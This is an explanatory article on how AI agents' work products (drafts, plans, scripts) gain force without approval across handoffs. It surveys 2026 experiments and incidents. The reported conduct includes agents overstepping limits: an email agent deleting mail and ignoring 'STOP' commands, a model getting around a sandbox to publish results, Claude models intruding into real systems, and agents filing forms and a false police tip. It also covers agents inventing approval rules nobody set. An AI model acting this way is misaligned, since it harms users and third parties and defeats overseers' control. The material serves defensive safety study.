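# Preventing work products from changing category without approval as they pass between AI agents

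## What it means for a work product to change category

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a task, picks an action such as searching a database or editing a file, reads the result and picks the next action. Developers often split a job among several agents that work in sequence. For example, one agent researches, another plans, a third writes code and a fourth deploys it. A *work product* is anything that one agent produces and another uses. Most work products are text, such as notes, summaries, plans, scripts and messages.

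A work product's category is its intended use, as distinct from its content. A draft is for comment, a plan is for execution, and a test message should go only to people in the test. When a work product passes through a chain of agents, its category can change, so that a draft is put into operation without a person's approval. Part of this problem is older than language models, and information-flow control, a branch of computer security, addresses it by tracking which data a program may trust. Language models add a new difficulty because they rewrite most of what they pass on.

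### Agents and handoffs

The agents in a chain usually differ in their instructions and tools. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, gives the example of a document reviewer that can read and search files but has no tool for changing them. A subagent is an agent that another agent, its parent, starts for a side task. It normally starts without the parent's conversation or tool results. Apart from its standing instructions and project files, it has only one string of text, which the parent wrote for it. When it finishes, only its final message goes back to the parent, which may summarise that message again.

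Such chains can grow large. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), subagents can start further subagents up to five levels deep, and a workflow can run tens to hundreds of agents in the background. A person is unlikely to read more than a fraction of what that many agents write to one another.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word *handoff* only for cases where a specialist agent takes control of the conversation. In the other pattern it describes, a manager agent calls specialists as tools and keeps ownership of the reply. In the wider sense, a handoff occurs whenever one agent passes a work product to another, usually as text that replaces the earlier context, so both patterns include handoffs. An agent can also hand work over to itself. When its history grows too long, its software replaces most of that history with a summary the agent has written, a step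 called *compaction*. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested agents after compaction, when the successor could no longer see the user's request and knew the task only through the summary.

The *executor*, the agent that acts on what it receives from earlier agents, often has the least information. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed their experiments in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* around this, giving the executor the final document, the goal and a list of possible actions, but not the full policy or the true state of approvals.

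### An example: deleting old customer records

Suppose a company asks four agents to reduce the cost of storing customer data.

| Agent | What it does | How it treats what it received | Missing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Writes: "One option is to delete customer records older than 24 months, pending legal review." | (start of the chain) | None: an option is only for discussion |
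| Planning agent | Lists "Delete customer records older than 24 months" as step 4 | An option as a decision | The data owner's choice of this option, and the legal review |
| Coding agent | Writes a deletion script and commits it to the company's code repository | A proposed plan as an order | Approval of the plan, and a review of the script |
| Release agent | Runs the script on the live database | A committed script as permission to run it | Approval to run this script on this database |

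*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) defines a *commit* as a recorded snapshot of a project's files. The *commit point*, by contrast, is the last moment when someone can still withhold an action with lasting effects. Here it falls just before the release agent starts the script. Until then, the chain has produced only text and code that anyone can discard.

Each agent in this chain acted normally for its role. Planning agents list steps, and coding agents write code for the steps in a plan. The words "pending legal review" disappeared at the first handoff, so the release agent had no way of knowing they were missing.

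A *promotion* is a change of category, such as from plan to commit, that permits more consequential use. Companies want promotions, since without them no option would become a plan. The fault in the example is that three promotions happened without approval from anyone entitled to grant them.

### Content, quality and category

The content of the work barely changed along the chain. Every version was about deleting customer records older than 24 months. The quality improved as a loose suggestion became a working script, perhaps with passing tests. The *category*, meaning what others may use a work product for, should have stayed the same.

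A draft is still a draft, however good it is. People confuse quality with category partly because, when humans write a document, several people have usually seen it by the time it is polished. A language model can write a polished document on the first attempt, so polish is poor evidence of who has seen it.

Philosophers of language distinguish the content of an utterance from its *force*, which is how the speaker means the listener to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Some acts also need authority. A passer-by who stands in front of an ocean liner and announces a new name for it hasn't named it. J. L. Austin called this kind of failure a misfire. People usually notice a misfire. An agent that writes "approved" without authority hasn't approved anything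 either, but the next agent may be unable to tell and may proceed as though the approval were valid.

The building industry makes the same separation in practice. Under the UK BIM Framework's *Guidance Part C Facilitating the common data environment (workflow and technical solutions)* (2020), on managing digital project files, a drawing has a revision code for its version and a separate status code for its permitted use. A drawing with status S3 is "suitable for review and comment", and nobody should buy materials or build from it. It remains preliminary even as the designers improve it from revision P01 to P02 to P03. It becomes a contractual document only after the lead firm authorises it and the client accepts it.

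### Silent reclassification

Let *c* be the category that a work product holds at the moment of use, as someone entitled to decide last set it. Let P(*c*) be the set of uses which that category permits, and R the set of uses that a recipient actually makes. A *silent reclassification* has occurred when

R ⊄ P(*c*),

that is, when at least one use lies outside the permitted set. For the research agent's note, P(*c*) might contain reading it, comparing it with other options, estimating its savings and sending it to the lawyers. Scheduling the deletion is not in that set, so the first reclassification happened in the plan, well before anyone lost data.

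The relation is adapted from work on agents' long-term memory. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it a false upgrade when a stored memory implies uses that its source does not permit. This test applies to the stored text, before any agent has acted on it. Counting changes at the moment of use, as above, leaves out misleading plans that nobody follows, which matters when someone has to decide whether a breach took place. Testing the stored text is better for finding weak points in a chain.

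Permission attaches to particular uses, so a category is more than a level of trust. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a calendar tool whose reports of free slots are reliable evidence that a slot is free, but not that the user wants to book it. An unapproved use is still a breach if the work product is true or the outcome is good. Even if the lawyers would have cleared the deletion, the release agent ran it without clearance. The definition works only if somebody has settled P(*c*) beforehand. If no one has decided what a "draft" is for, the definition can't determine whether a particular use changes the draft's category.

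### Three hard cases

Suppose the company's lawyer approves the deletion script and an agent then edits it. The edited file is a new work product, and it is a draft again. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), which proposes rules for releases made up of several files, requires an approval to name the type of decision, the approver's role, the exact version, the time and a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file and that changes when the file does. Approval of one file does not extend to another unless an explicit policy allows it. Even a two-character edit can matter, such as changing 24 months to 12. A company can exempt small corrections if someone entitled to do so writes the exemption.

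An unchanged file can cause the same problem. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* covers deployments where the file a reviewer sees leads to other files, one of which sets the permissions the deployment grants. If the deletion script reads its cut-off date from a settings file, an agent can change the cut-off without changing the script's fingerprint. Approval then needs to cover the script together with its settings.

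A plan approved in outline is a harder case, because someone with authority did approve it. Suppose the data owner approves a plan with the heading "reduce stored customer data", and the planning agent later adds a deletion step under it. The approval covers working out the details, but not carrying out a step that wasn't in the plan when the owner approved it. The building guidance has separate codes for partial sign-off with comments, and a drawing with one of these codes keeps its preliminary revision number.

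In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same plan can have different permitted uses depending on which kind of approval the user gives. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent's planning mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. The user can then let the agent proceed while a second model reviews its actions, or can keep approving each edit themselves. By default, the second model blocks production deployments and mass deletion in cloud storage, so even the broader approval excludes steps much like the last one in the records example.

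The third difficulty is an approval that someone later withdraws. In one of Chu's test tasks, an approver allowed an agent to rename a folder at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3. The agent's summary kept the approval, added a condition about a maintenance window and left out the withdrawal. The successor renamed the folder in two of four runs, and in none of four when Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler. These are too few runs to estimate a rate, but they illustrate the mechanism. The renaming counts as a silent reclassification because the definition uses the category at the moment of use, and by then the approval was only a record of a past decision and no longer gave permission. The renaming would have been legitimate if it had happened before step 3, even if the approver regretted it later.

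Withdrawals can also be partial. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a buyer with permission to order lunches and coffee from one vendor. An approver then narrows the permission to lunches. A later entry in the company's purchasing software, which cannot grant permission, lists the vendor under lunches and reception refreshments. The agent that maintains the memory copies this into the stored permission, so an order for refreshments now looks valid. The paper distinguishes what the history authorises from what the memory represents as authorised. When the two differ, an executor that correctly follows its record can still break the rule.

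### Gaining force and losing force

In some failures, a work product gains force. A suggestion becomes an order, or a report becomes a fact that an agent may act on. Zhan and colleagues built test cases in which an assistant's suggestion becomes a user's decision and an outside procedure becomes a standing rule. This also happened in the records example, when an option became step 4.

In other cases, a restriction loses force. Sun and colleagues give the example of a vendor summary that must have security approval before it is sent. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The handoff mentions the gap but describes the approval as a formality for later, and the executor acknowledges the gap and asks to send the summary anyway. A search of the handoff for the word "approval" would have found it, but the handoff no longer linked the missing approval to the ban on sending. Sun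 and colleagues break such a restriction into four parts: the stop itself, the unmet condition, the person who can meet it and a safe alternative. For the deletion, these would be "do not delete", the legal review, the company's lawyer and keeping the records for now. If a planning agent writes "legal review recommended", its note still mentions the review but no longer forbids the deletion.

Both failures let the recipient go beyond the permitted set of uses. This can happen because a product gains force, or because a restriction loses force and the recipient acts as if the uses it removed were still permitted. If a summary leaves out an approval, a cautious executor asks an unnecessary question, but if it leaves out a restriction, the executor may do what the restriction forbade. A chain that requires approval for every consequential action is therefore less exposed to forgotten restrictions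 than one that allows anything not forbidden.

When a work product gains force, agents can also become too cautious. Chu found summaries in which agents told their successors to request approval for publishing on an internal wiki, although the task allowed it freely. Often the agent had earlier guessed that it might need approval, and the guess became a requirement in the summary, which led to a needless request.

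### Instructions in prompts and checks in code

Three kinds of record help prevent unapproved category changes. A *label* is a machine-readable mark, kept outside the text, that gives a work product's category, source or trust level. *Provenance* is the record of what went into a work product, who made it and the steps that produced it. An *approval record* is a stored decision that names the exact work product, the action allowed, the approver and the conditions.

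None of them prevents an action unless something consults it beforehand. The company could write "never delete customer data without legal approval" into the release agent's prompt, where it would be one influence on the model's output among everything else in the context. Or the company could write a small program that intercepts every deletion command and refuses it unless a matching approval record exists. Because the program runs outside the model, a persuasive plan has no effect on it.

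*Steering Claude Code* calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for preventing things that must never happen. The model usually follows the instruction, but may fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or after reading a file that contains hostile instructions. Compaction can also remove the instruction, as happened in February 2026 to an email agent that Cerruti and colleagues mention. Claude Code's alternative is the *hook*, a handler that the software runs at fixed points, such as before each tool call. A hook can deny the call, and compaction does not affect it. However, some hooks use a language model to decide, so they again depend on a model's judgement rather than a fixed rule.

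Prompts can work well in tests. When Sun and colleagues gave executors damaged handoffs, 85.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action. A mild prompt to check for visible authorisation cut this to 1.6%, and a strict one cut it to zero in 128 runs. But these were synthetic tasks with a short list of possible actions, unlike the long sessions and hostile files that worry Anthropic. The prompts also left the handoffs damaged for any later agent that might use them. Code, by contrast, fails if the planning agent can write approval records itself, because the program will find a matching record and let the deletion run.

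## Cases in which agents' work changed category without approval

The deletion of customer records described above is invented, but between February and October 2026 companies and news organisations reported several real cases in which an agent's work reached people or systems in a form that nobody had approved. The main causes were a lost instruction, conflicting instructions, a wrong belief about the surroundings, and the lack of any check between writing and publishing. Some cases had more than one cause and are grouped below by the one with the best evidence.

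### A lost instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent access to her email. The agent ran on her own computer through OpenClaw, an open-source program. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The agent deleted messages instead of giving her a list of suggestions. Cerruti and colleagues put the number deleted at over two hundred.

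Yue said her large inbox had triggered compaction and her instruction was lost in the process. The same request had worked well on a small trial inbox, but that trial was too short to trigger compaction, so it could not have exposed this fault.

Compaction plausibly explains why the agent started deleting mail, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop. A screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, while the agent kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it. Beforehand, she had tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files. In a reply that Windows Central quoted in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out. The agent could delete mail throughout, and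 its only restraint was an instruction in its context to wait.

### Conflicting instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. In an internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step.

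OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results as a pull request, a proposed change to a code repository, on the public site GitHub. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, should have blocked the upload, but the model got around it and turned an internal result into a public submission.

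OpenAI's instruction had more authority than the contest's, because OpenAI was entitled to decide where its result went, whereas the contest's organisers were only telling entrants how to enter. But both instructions reached the model as text, and nothing outside the model enforced the difference. Earlier models had faced the same conflict but gave up on the pull request when the sandbox stopped them. The set-up therefore already had this weakness before a more persistent model exposed it.

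OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other entrants had already read it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The model found the pull request, used its method and credited it. Closing the page could not make the result private again, though the result was correct and useful and OpenAI reports no harm from its release.

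OpenAI paused access to the model because of this and similar incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. Forgetting may also have contributed to the pull request, though OpenAI attributes the pull request only to the contest's instructions.

### A wrong belief about the surroundings

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, where a model attacks practice targets so that researchers can measure its skill. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and the exercise became a real intrusion.

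The false belief is only part of the explanation. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then reran the model from that point. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Correcting an agent's beliefs may not be enough to stop it. A working barrier between the test and the internet would have protected the outside systems whatever the model believed.

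### No check between writing and publishing

In March 2026 an employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse it. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was supposed to see the agent's answer, but the agent posted it to the forum without asking. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could reach company and user data they had no right to see. Meta rated this a "SEV1", its second-highest severity level. It told reporters that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

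The answer changed category twice. The agent posted a private draft to a forum, and a person then treated the post as instructions. A confirmation step before posting would have stopped the first change, and testing the advice would probably have stopped the second. Meta's spokesperson emphasized the second, saying that the agent had only answered a question and that the employee knew from a footer that the answer came from a bot. But the footer identified only the answer's source, so readers could not tell from it that the engineer had not yet reviewed the answer. The Verge could not establish whether the engineer had meant to post the answer eventually.

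Work produced for a test can also change category without approval. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes the best-known example. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was tasked with inventing example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case, and so submitted a made-up example to the police as a tip.

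The direct harm was small because the tip ended up marked as spam. But Anthropic did not notify the police until 7 October, 81 days later, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

It is hard to say which rule the model broke, because its task was to perform examples, and performing a form-filling task on a live website can mean submitting the form. Nobody seems to have decided in advance whether sending an example was allowed.

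In a clearer case from the same report, Anderson writes that a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission, so the forms were meant to remain drafts. This appears to be the incident described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), which reports twenty visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and nineteen in August. The department had processed none of them when the problem was discovered. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that practice environments had failed to load beforehand, which would mean the test relied on a safe copy of the site that was unavailable.

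Anthropic thinks that clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of these failures, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). But the company notes that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it does not rely on wording alone. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

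### Which cases involved a handoff between agents

None of these cases involved a chain of agents like the one in the records example.

| Case | Meant to be | Became | Main cause | Who passed work to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent | List of suggestions | Deletions | Lost instruction | One agent to itself, through compaction |
| OpenAI's contest result | Internal message | Public submission | Conflicting instructions | One agent to the public, including another company's agent |
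| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Practice attack | Real intrusion | Wrong belief about the surroundings | No handoff: one agent acting alone |
| Meta's forum answer | Private draft | Post, then instructions | No check before posting | One agent to a person |
| Police tip | Made-up example | Tip in a murder case | No check before sending | One agent to a public agency |
| Visa forms | Unsent drafts | Filed applications | No check before sending | One agent to a public agency |

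The email case counts as a handoff only if the term includes compaction. In OpenAI's case, work passed from one agent to another only after the unapproved publication, and Claude Opus 4.7 had no reason to think that a public pull request was prohibited.

The cases are therefore good evidence that agents' work can change category without approval, but weak evidence about chains of agents in particular. The published incidents don't show whether chains fail this way less often or whether outsiders hear less about it because the faulty step stays inside a company's own systems.

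### What a study of multi-agent failures adds

Research on failures within groups of agents fills part of this gap. The best-known classification is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They collected 200 traces (complete records of agents' messages and actions) from seven open-source systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines.

Six expert annotators coded the traces using grounded theory, a social science method of building categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. To test whether the categories were clear, three annotators independently labelled the same 15 traces. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

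The result was 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews several such taxonomies, gives each group's share of the failures. The middle column below lists the types most relevant to changes of category.

| Group | Types relevant to category | Group's share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | Disobeying the task's instructions; losing conversation history | 41.77% |
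| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input | 36.94% |
| Task verification | Missing, incomplete or incorrect checks | 21.30% |

Losing conversation history matches the email case, and missing checks match the Meta case. In the records example, the planning agent dropped the words "pending legal review", which is close to withholding information.

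The shares are percentages of the failures that the annotators found, so they add up to about 100% and do not measure the chance that a run will fail. They are also far too high as estimates of category change, because each group includes unrelated problems. The first group, for example, includes cases in which agents repeated steps they had already finished.

The larger limitation is that MAST defines failure as not achieving the task's intended objectives, regardless of whether the agents had authority for what they did. In the records example, the agents cut storage costs as their task required, so the annotators could have counted that run as a success. They might have counted a chain that stopped to wait for the lawyer as a failure, because the records were still there. MAST shows that agents lose information and skip checks, which can lead to unapproved use, but it does not measure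 how often work changes category.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* instead criticizes MAST for concentrating on faults in a system's design, such as ambiguous prompts and badly specified roles, and argues that it should be combined with work on failures that arise in other ways. A newer taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers how errors spread when agents discuss a problem over several rounds. It includes only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it would also omit an unapproved action that gave the right result.

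### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Public reports don't establish how often agents' work changes category without approval, because they include neither the total number of unapproved changes nor the number of occasions on which one could have happened.

The rate of cybersecurity incidents Anthropic found depended heavily on which transcripts it searched. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That scan missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The rate fell to one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included so many transcripts in which a break-in was never likely. Neither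 rate measures the risk for a company that runs agents in its own business.

Even the first denominator is hard for outsiders to interpret. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered.

The count of incidents depends on what people look for and choose to disclose. Anthropic searched widely but reported only cases at least as serious as the four break-ins, then described milder ones, such as the police tip, a month later. The email case became public because Yue posted about it, and the Meta case because the news site The Information reported it. A company that finds an unapproved change in its own systems and fixes it before anyone outside notices often has no reason to publish.

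Public databases inherit these gaps. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on Yue's own account and was added in June, though the event happened in February. Its title describes the agent as trying to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, reports that it deleted hundreds. A count of deleted messages would therefore depend on which entry was used.

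An agent's restraint is recorded even less often, because nobody files a report when an agent asks before deleting something or leaves a form unsent. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide how many times an agent faces the choice and can record every outcome.

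## What is lost and invented when one agent summarises for the next

In 2026 several groups of researchers ran experiments on handoffs between agents. The summaries often kept the facts of a task but lost the restrictions on it. Less often, they contained a permission or prohibition that nobody had issued. The rates ranged from under 3% to over 97% depending on the model and the set-up, so a single rate is hard to interpret without the details of the experiment.

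### How a summary can keep a topic and drop its force

Suppose the company in the records example adds a reviewing agent, which notices that the legal review hasn't happened. The agent records a *blocker*, Sun and colleagues' term for the kind of four-part restriction described earlier. Its fields are the stop status, the prerequisite, the owner and the fallback. The agents further down the chain might then write the following.

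| Author | Text | What remains of the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing agent | "Do not delete any records until the company's lawyer approves. Keep them until then." | All four fields |
| Summarising agent | "Delete records older than 24 months, subject to legal review." | The prerequisite and a weak stop |
| Planning agent | "Step 4: delete old records. Step 5: confirm legal review." | The prerequisite, as a task for later |
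| Coding agent | "Script ready to run. Legal review to be confirmed afterwards." | The topic |

Each of these edits is easy to defend. The summarising agent shortens two sentences to one. The planning agent puts everything into a numbered list, where a condition that must hold before step 4 looks like another task. The coding agent reports the list as it found it. The words "legal review" are still there after all three handoffs, but the requirement that the review come before the deletion is lost, and an executor that reads only the last line has no reason to wait.

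*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term *constraint drift* for the wider pattern, in which a constraint still appears in a prompt or summary but no longer governs the action that matters. Drift can build up anywhere in a long run, including in an agent's persistent memory, but it is easiest to measure at a single handoff, where a researcher can compare the input with the output.

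### What happens to a blocker in a handoff

Sun and colleagues made this comparison with invented office tasks, such as sharing restricted documents or exporting customer data. Their main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations. In each run, a reviewing model that could see the full policy identified the blocker, a second model call wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action. The reviewer found the blocker every time and nobody granted approval along the way, so the correct answer never changed.

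Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as *deactivated* when the handoff no longer made the action wait for the condition. The handoff could have turned the condition into a caveat, postponed it, or omitted a field that the executor needed. When the handoff repeated the blocker in full, there were no deactivations and no forbidden actions. They then steered the writer in five ways.

| Transformation | How the handoff treats the blocker | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
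|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership deferral | Leaves the approval for a later agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence | Absorbs it into repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Multihop compression | Shortens it over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Plan assimilation | Fits it into a plan that already exists | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | Sets an earlier approval or exception in its place | 38.3% | 24.2% |

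Multihop compression damaged almost every handoff but led to only about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. One possible reason is that a bare summary merely fails to stop the executor, whereas a note that leaves approval to someone later implies that work can continue until then. When the writer had to compress the text but keep the fields separate, only 27.8% of handoffs lost the blocker's force, and no executor took a forbidden action.

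To test repairs, the researchers ran each of 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through two executor set-ups. With the handoffs unchanged, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and took a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, it recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs and took no forbidden actions.

A related comparison used newly written handoffs and restored one field at a time. Without any repair, 81.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Restoring only the prerequisite, for example that a security approval was missing, left the rate at 73.4%. Restoring only the owner cut it to 21.9%, only the fallback to 10.9%, and only the stop to zero. The executors could know that an approval was missing and still go ahead, because nothing in the handoff connected the missing approval to a ban.

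The prompt to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6% but left the blocker deactivated in 95.3% of the same handoffs. A company that checks only its chain's final action would miss the deactivated blockers.

The rates in this experiment are high partly by design. The executor's standard instructions were to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats, so once a blocker had become a caveat, going ahead was close to following instructions. The experiment also deliberately pressured the writer to defer approval, so the 76.7% deactivation rate applies to agents under that pressure and does not measure how often they defer approvals unprompted. The several handoffs in multihop compression all took place within one model response. A small check with separate agents in AutoGen and LangGraph, two common frameworks for building agent systems, gave similar results,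 but with only eight runs per condition.

The scoring looks sound on the main point, whether the blocker still worked. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from, and their majority agreed with the original scoring on this point 93% of the time. The majority agreed only 65% of the time on whether the handoff named an owner, so the figures for that field are less reliable.

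### Facts survive short summaries better than limits on their use

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied privacy in *Facts Without Rules*. Their tasks contain phrases such as "for the scheduler only" or "do not include in the final report", which limit what a recipient may do with a fact, much as a category limits what a recipient may do with a work product. A breach in their tasks is a disclosure rather than an unapproved action.

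The study used 36 scenarios from seven kinds of office work, including scheduling, HR and legal compliance. A model judge scored each limiting phrase as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0) in the summary, and scored the facts needed for the task the same way. The table gives the average score for the limiting phrases.

| Model | Ordinary range of summary formats | 40-word limit | 25-word limit |
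|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The facts scored at least 0.97 in every cell. Under the 25-word limit, between a quarter and two fifths of the limiting phrases disappeared entirely but no facts did, so compression removed information unevenly.

Relabelling a restriction in the prompt doesn't look like a dependable way to protect it. Wang and colleagues changed the label on these phrases from "context" to "instructions" to test whether models drop them because they treat them as background. The score moved by no more than about 0.07 in either direction, and it is still unclear why models drop the phrases.

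The wording of the restriction mattered much more at the next step, when an agent wrote for an outside audience. With no restriction in the handoff, GPT-5-mini disclosed the sensitive fact in 44 of 48 runs. That fell to 35 with "use discretion", 6 with "please consider not disclosing", and 2 with an explicit constraint or a direct order. DeepSeek-R1-32B went from 38 to 24, then 5, then 2. These counts include only exact phrases and known aliases. A stricter count that includes paraphrases is mostly higher, but the sharp drop comes at the same wording. Politeness did little harm as long as the wording specified what not to do. By the same reasoning, "do not run this" is probably a much better restriction on a deletion plan than "preliminary", which is probably weak.

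The researchers also replaced the phrases with an *allowlist*, a machine-readable field listing who may see each fact. With a correct allowlist, two of the models leaked nothing in 48 runs and Qwen3-32B leaked in 4. With a list that reversed the permissions, the three models leaked in 44, 38 and 35 runs, about as often as with no restriction. When 5% of the audience labels were wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked twice and DeepSeek-R1-32B three times. The correct lists came from the researchers' own answer key. In a real chain, someone has to fill in the field, and an agent that misreads a restriction will write a wrong label that looks official.

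Giving an agent a short, clear restriction can prevent leaks better than giving it the full history and leaving it to find the restriction itself. In one control experiment, an agent that read the whole original conversation, including the limits, leaked in 20 of 48 runs with GPT-5-mini and 11 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. An agent that received a handoff with an explicit restriction leaked in 2 and 1 runs, respectively.

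### How the arrangement of agents affects the loss

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) compared three arrangements on a bank's background checks of its customers: a single agent, a three-stage pipeline, and a coordinating agent with several subagents. They counted how often an agent discovered a fact that triggered a duty under the bank's policy, but the fact went missing across two handoffs.

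With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, the pipeline lost 9 of 16 such facts (56%) and the coordinated team lost 22 of 26 (85%). With OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, the pipeline lost 1 of 30 (3%) and the team lost 1 of 18 (6%). The gap between the models is too wide to be chance, but the individual rates are imprecise. One loss in 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 26%.

The single agent lost nothing with either model, but only because it had no handoff. This doesn't show that single agents follow policy. Across all arrangements, only 8 of 596 runs both finished the task and complied with the rules, so most failed for other reasons too. The coordinated Qwen team asked better questions and discovered relevant facts in 27 of 100 runs, against 16 for the single agent, but in 22 of those 27 runs it lost the facts before they reached the agent that had to decide.

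The losses caused opposite mistakes. In one task, the summary left out a hidden owner of the customer's business, so the bank failed to screen that person. In another, it left out that the customer's date of birth and nationality didn't match those of a politician with the same name, so the case was escalated for investigation unnecessarily.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparation but reserves the last step. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter but not fax it, even though it has tools for both. The tasks involved no attacker and no deceptive text. Averaged over five models, a reserved action was carried out in 0.4% of tasks by a single agent, 0.7% by a network of equals that passed work among themselves, and 11.7% by teams under a supervisor. The rate rose from 2.7% with one level of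 supervisors to 19.8% with three, while the share of tasks completed rose by only 4.6 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to restatement, in which a supervisor rewords the task and the agent that holds the tools never sees the user's own words, but their figures only partly support that explanation. Qwen3.7 Plus, in a team with three levels, carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a lost or weakened restriction in just 1.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.0% and 1.0%. The judge missed about one in six losses when the researchers checked it against human labels, which is far too few to explain the difference. Most of those agents seem to have overstepped a restriction that had reached them intact. Something else about deep teams must contribute, perhaps the larger number of agents with tools and a task to finish.

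The paper also compares two defences. One derives a policy from the user's original request and checks every action against it, regardless of what the handoffs contain. This reduced unauthorised actions with every model and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. The other passes the policy down the chain and lets each agent narrow it but never widen it. This stopped unauthorised actions completely, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the task required, because delegating agents could not foresee what the later work would need and passed on restrictions that were too tight.

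Xu and colleagues mention a real incident with a similar structure. In July 2026 a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had never authorised. This is a rare public case in which one agent had passed work to another before the harm. But nobody has published the handoff, so it isn't clear whether it left out the limit to one folder or the subagent ignored that limit.

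### Permissions and rules that nobody issued

A summary can also add information. Chu measured how often this happens, using tasks with a *permission ledger*, a table outside the model that lists whether each action on each target is allowed, is forbidden or needs a named person's approval. A log records every approval, refusal and withdrawal. With the ledger and the log, Chu could check any sentence about permissions in a summary against the facts at that moment.

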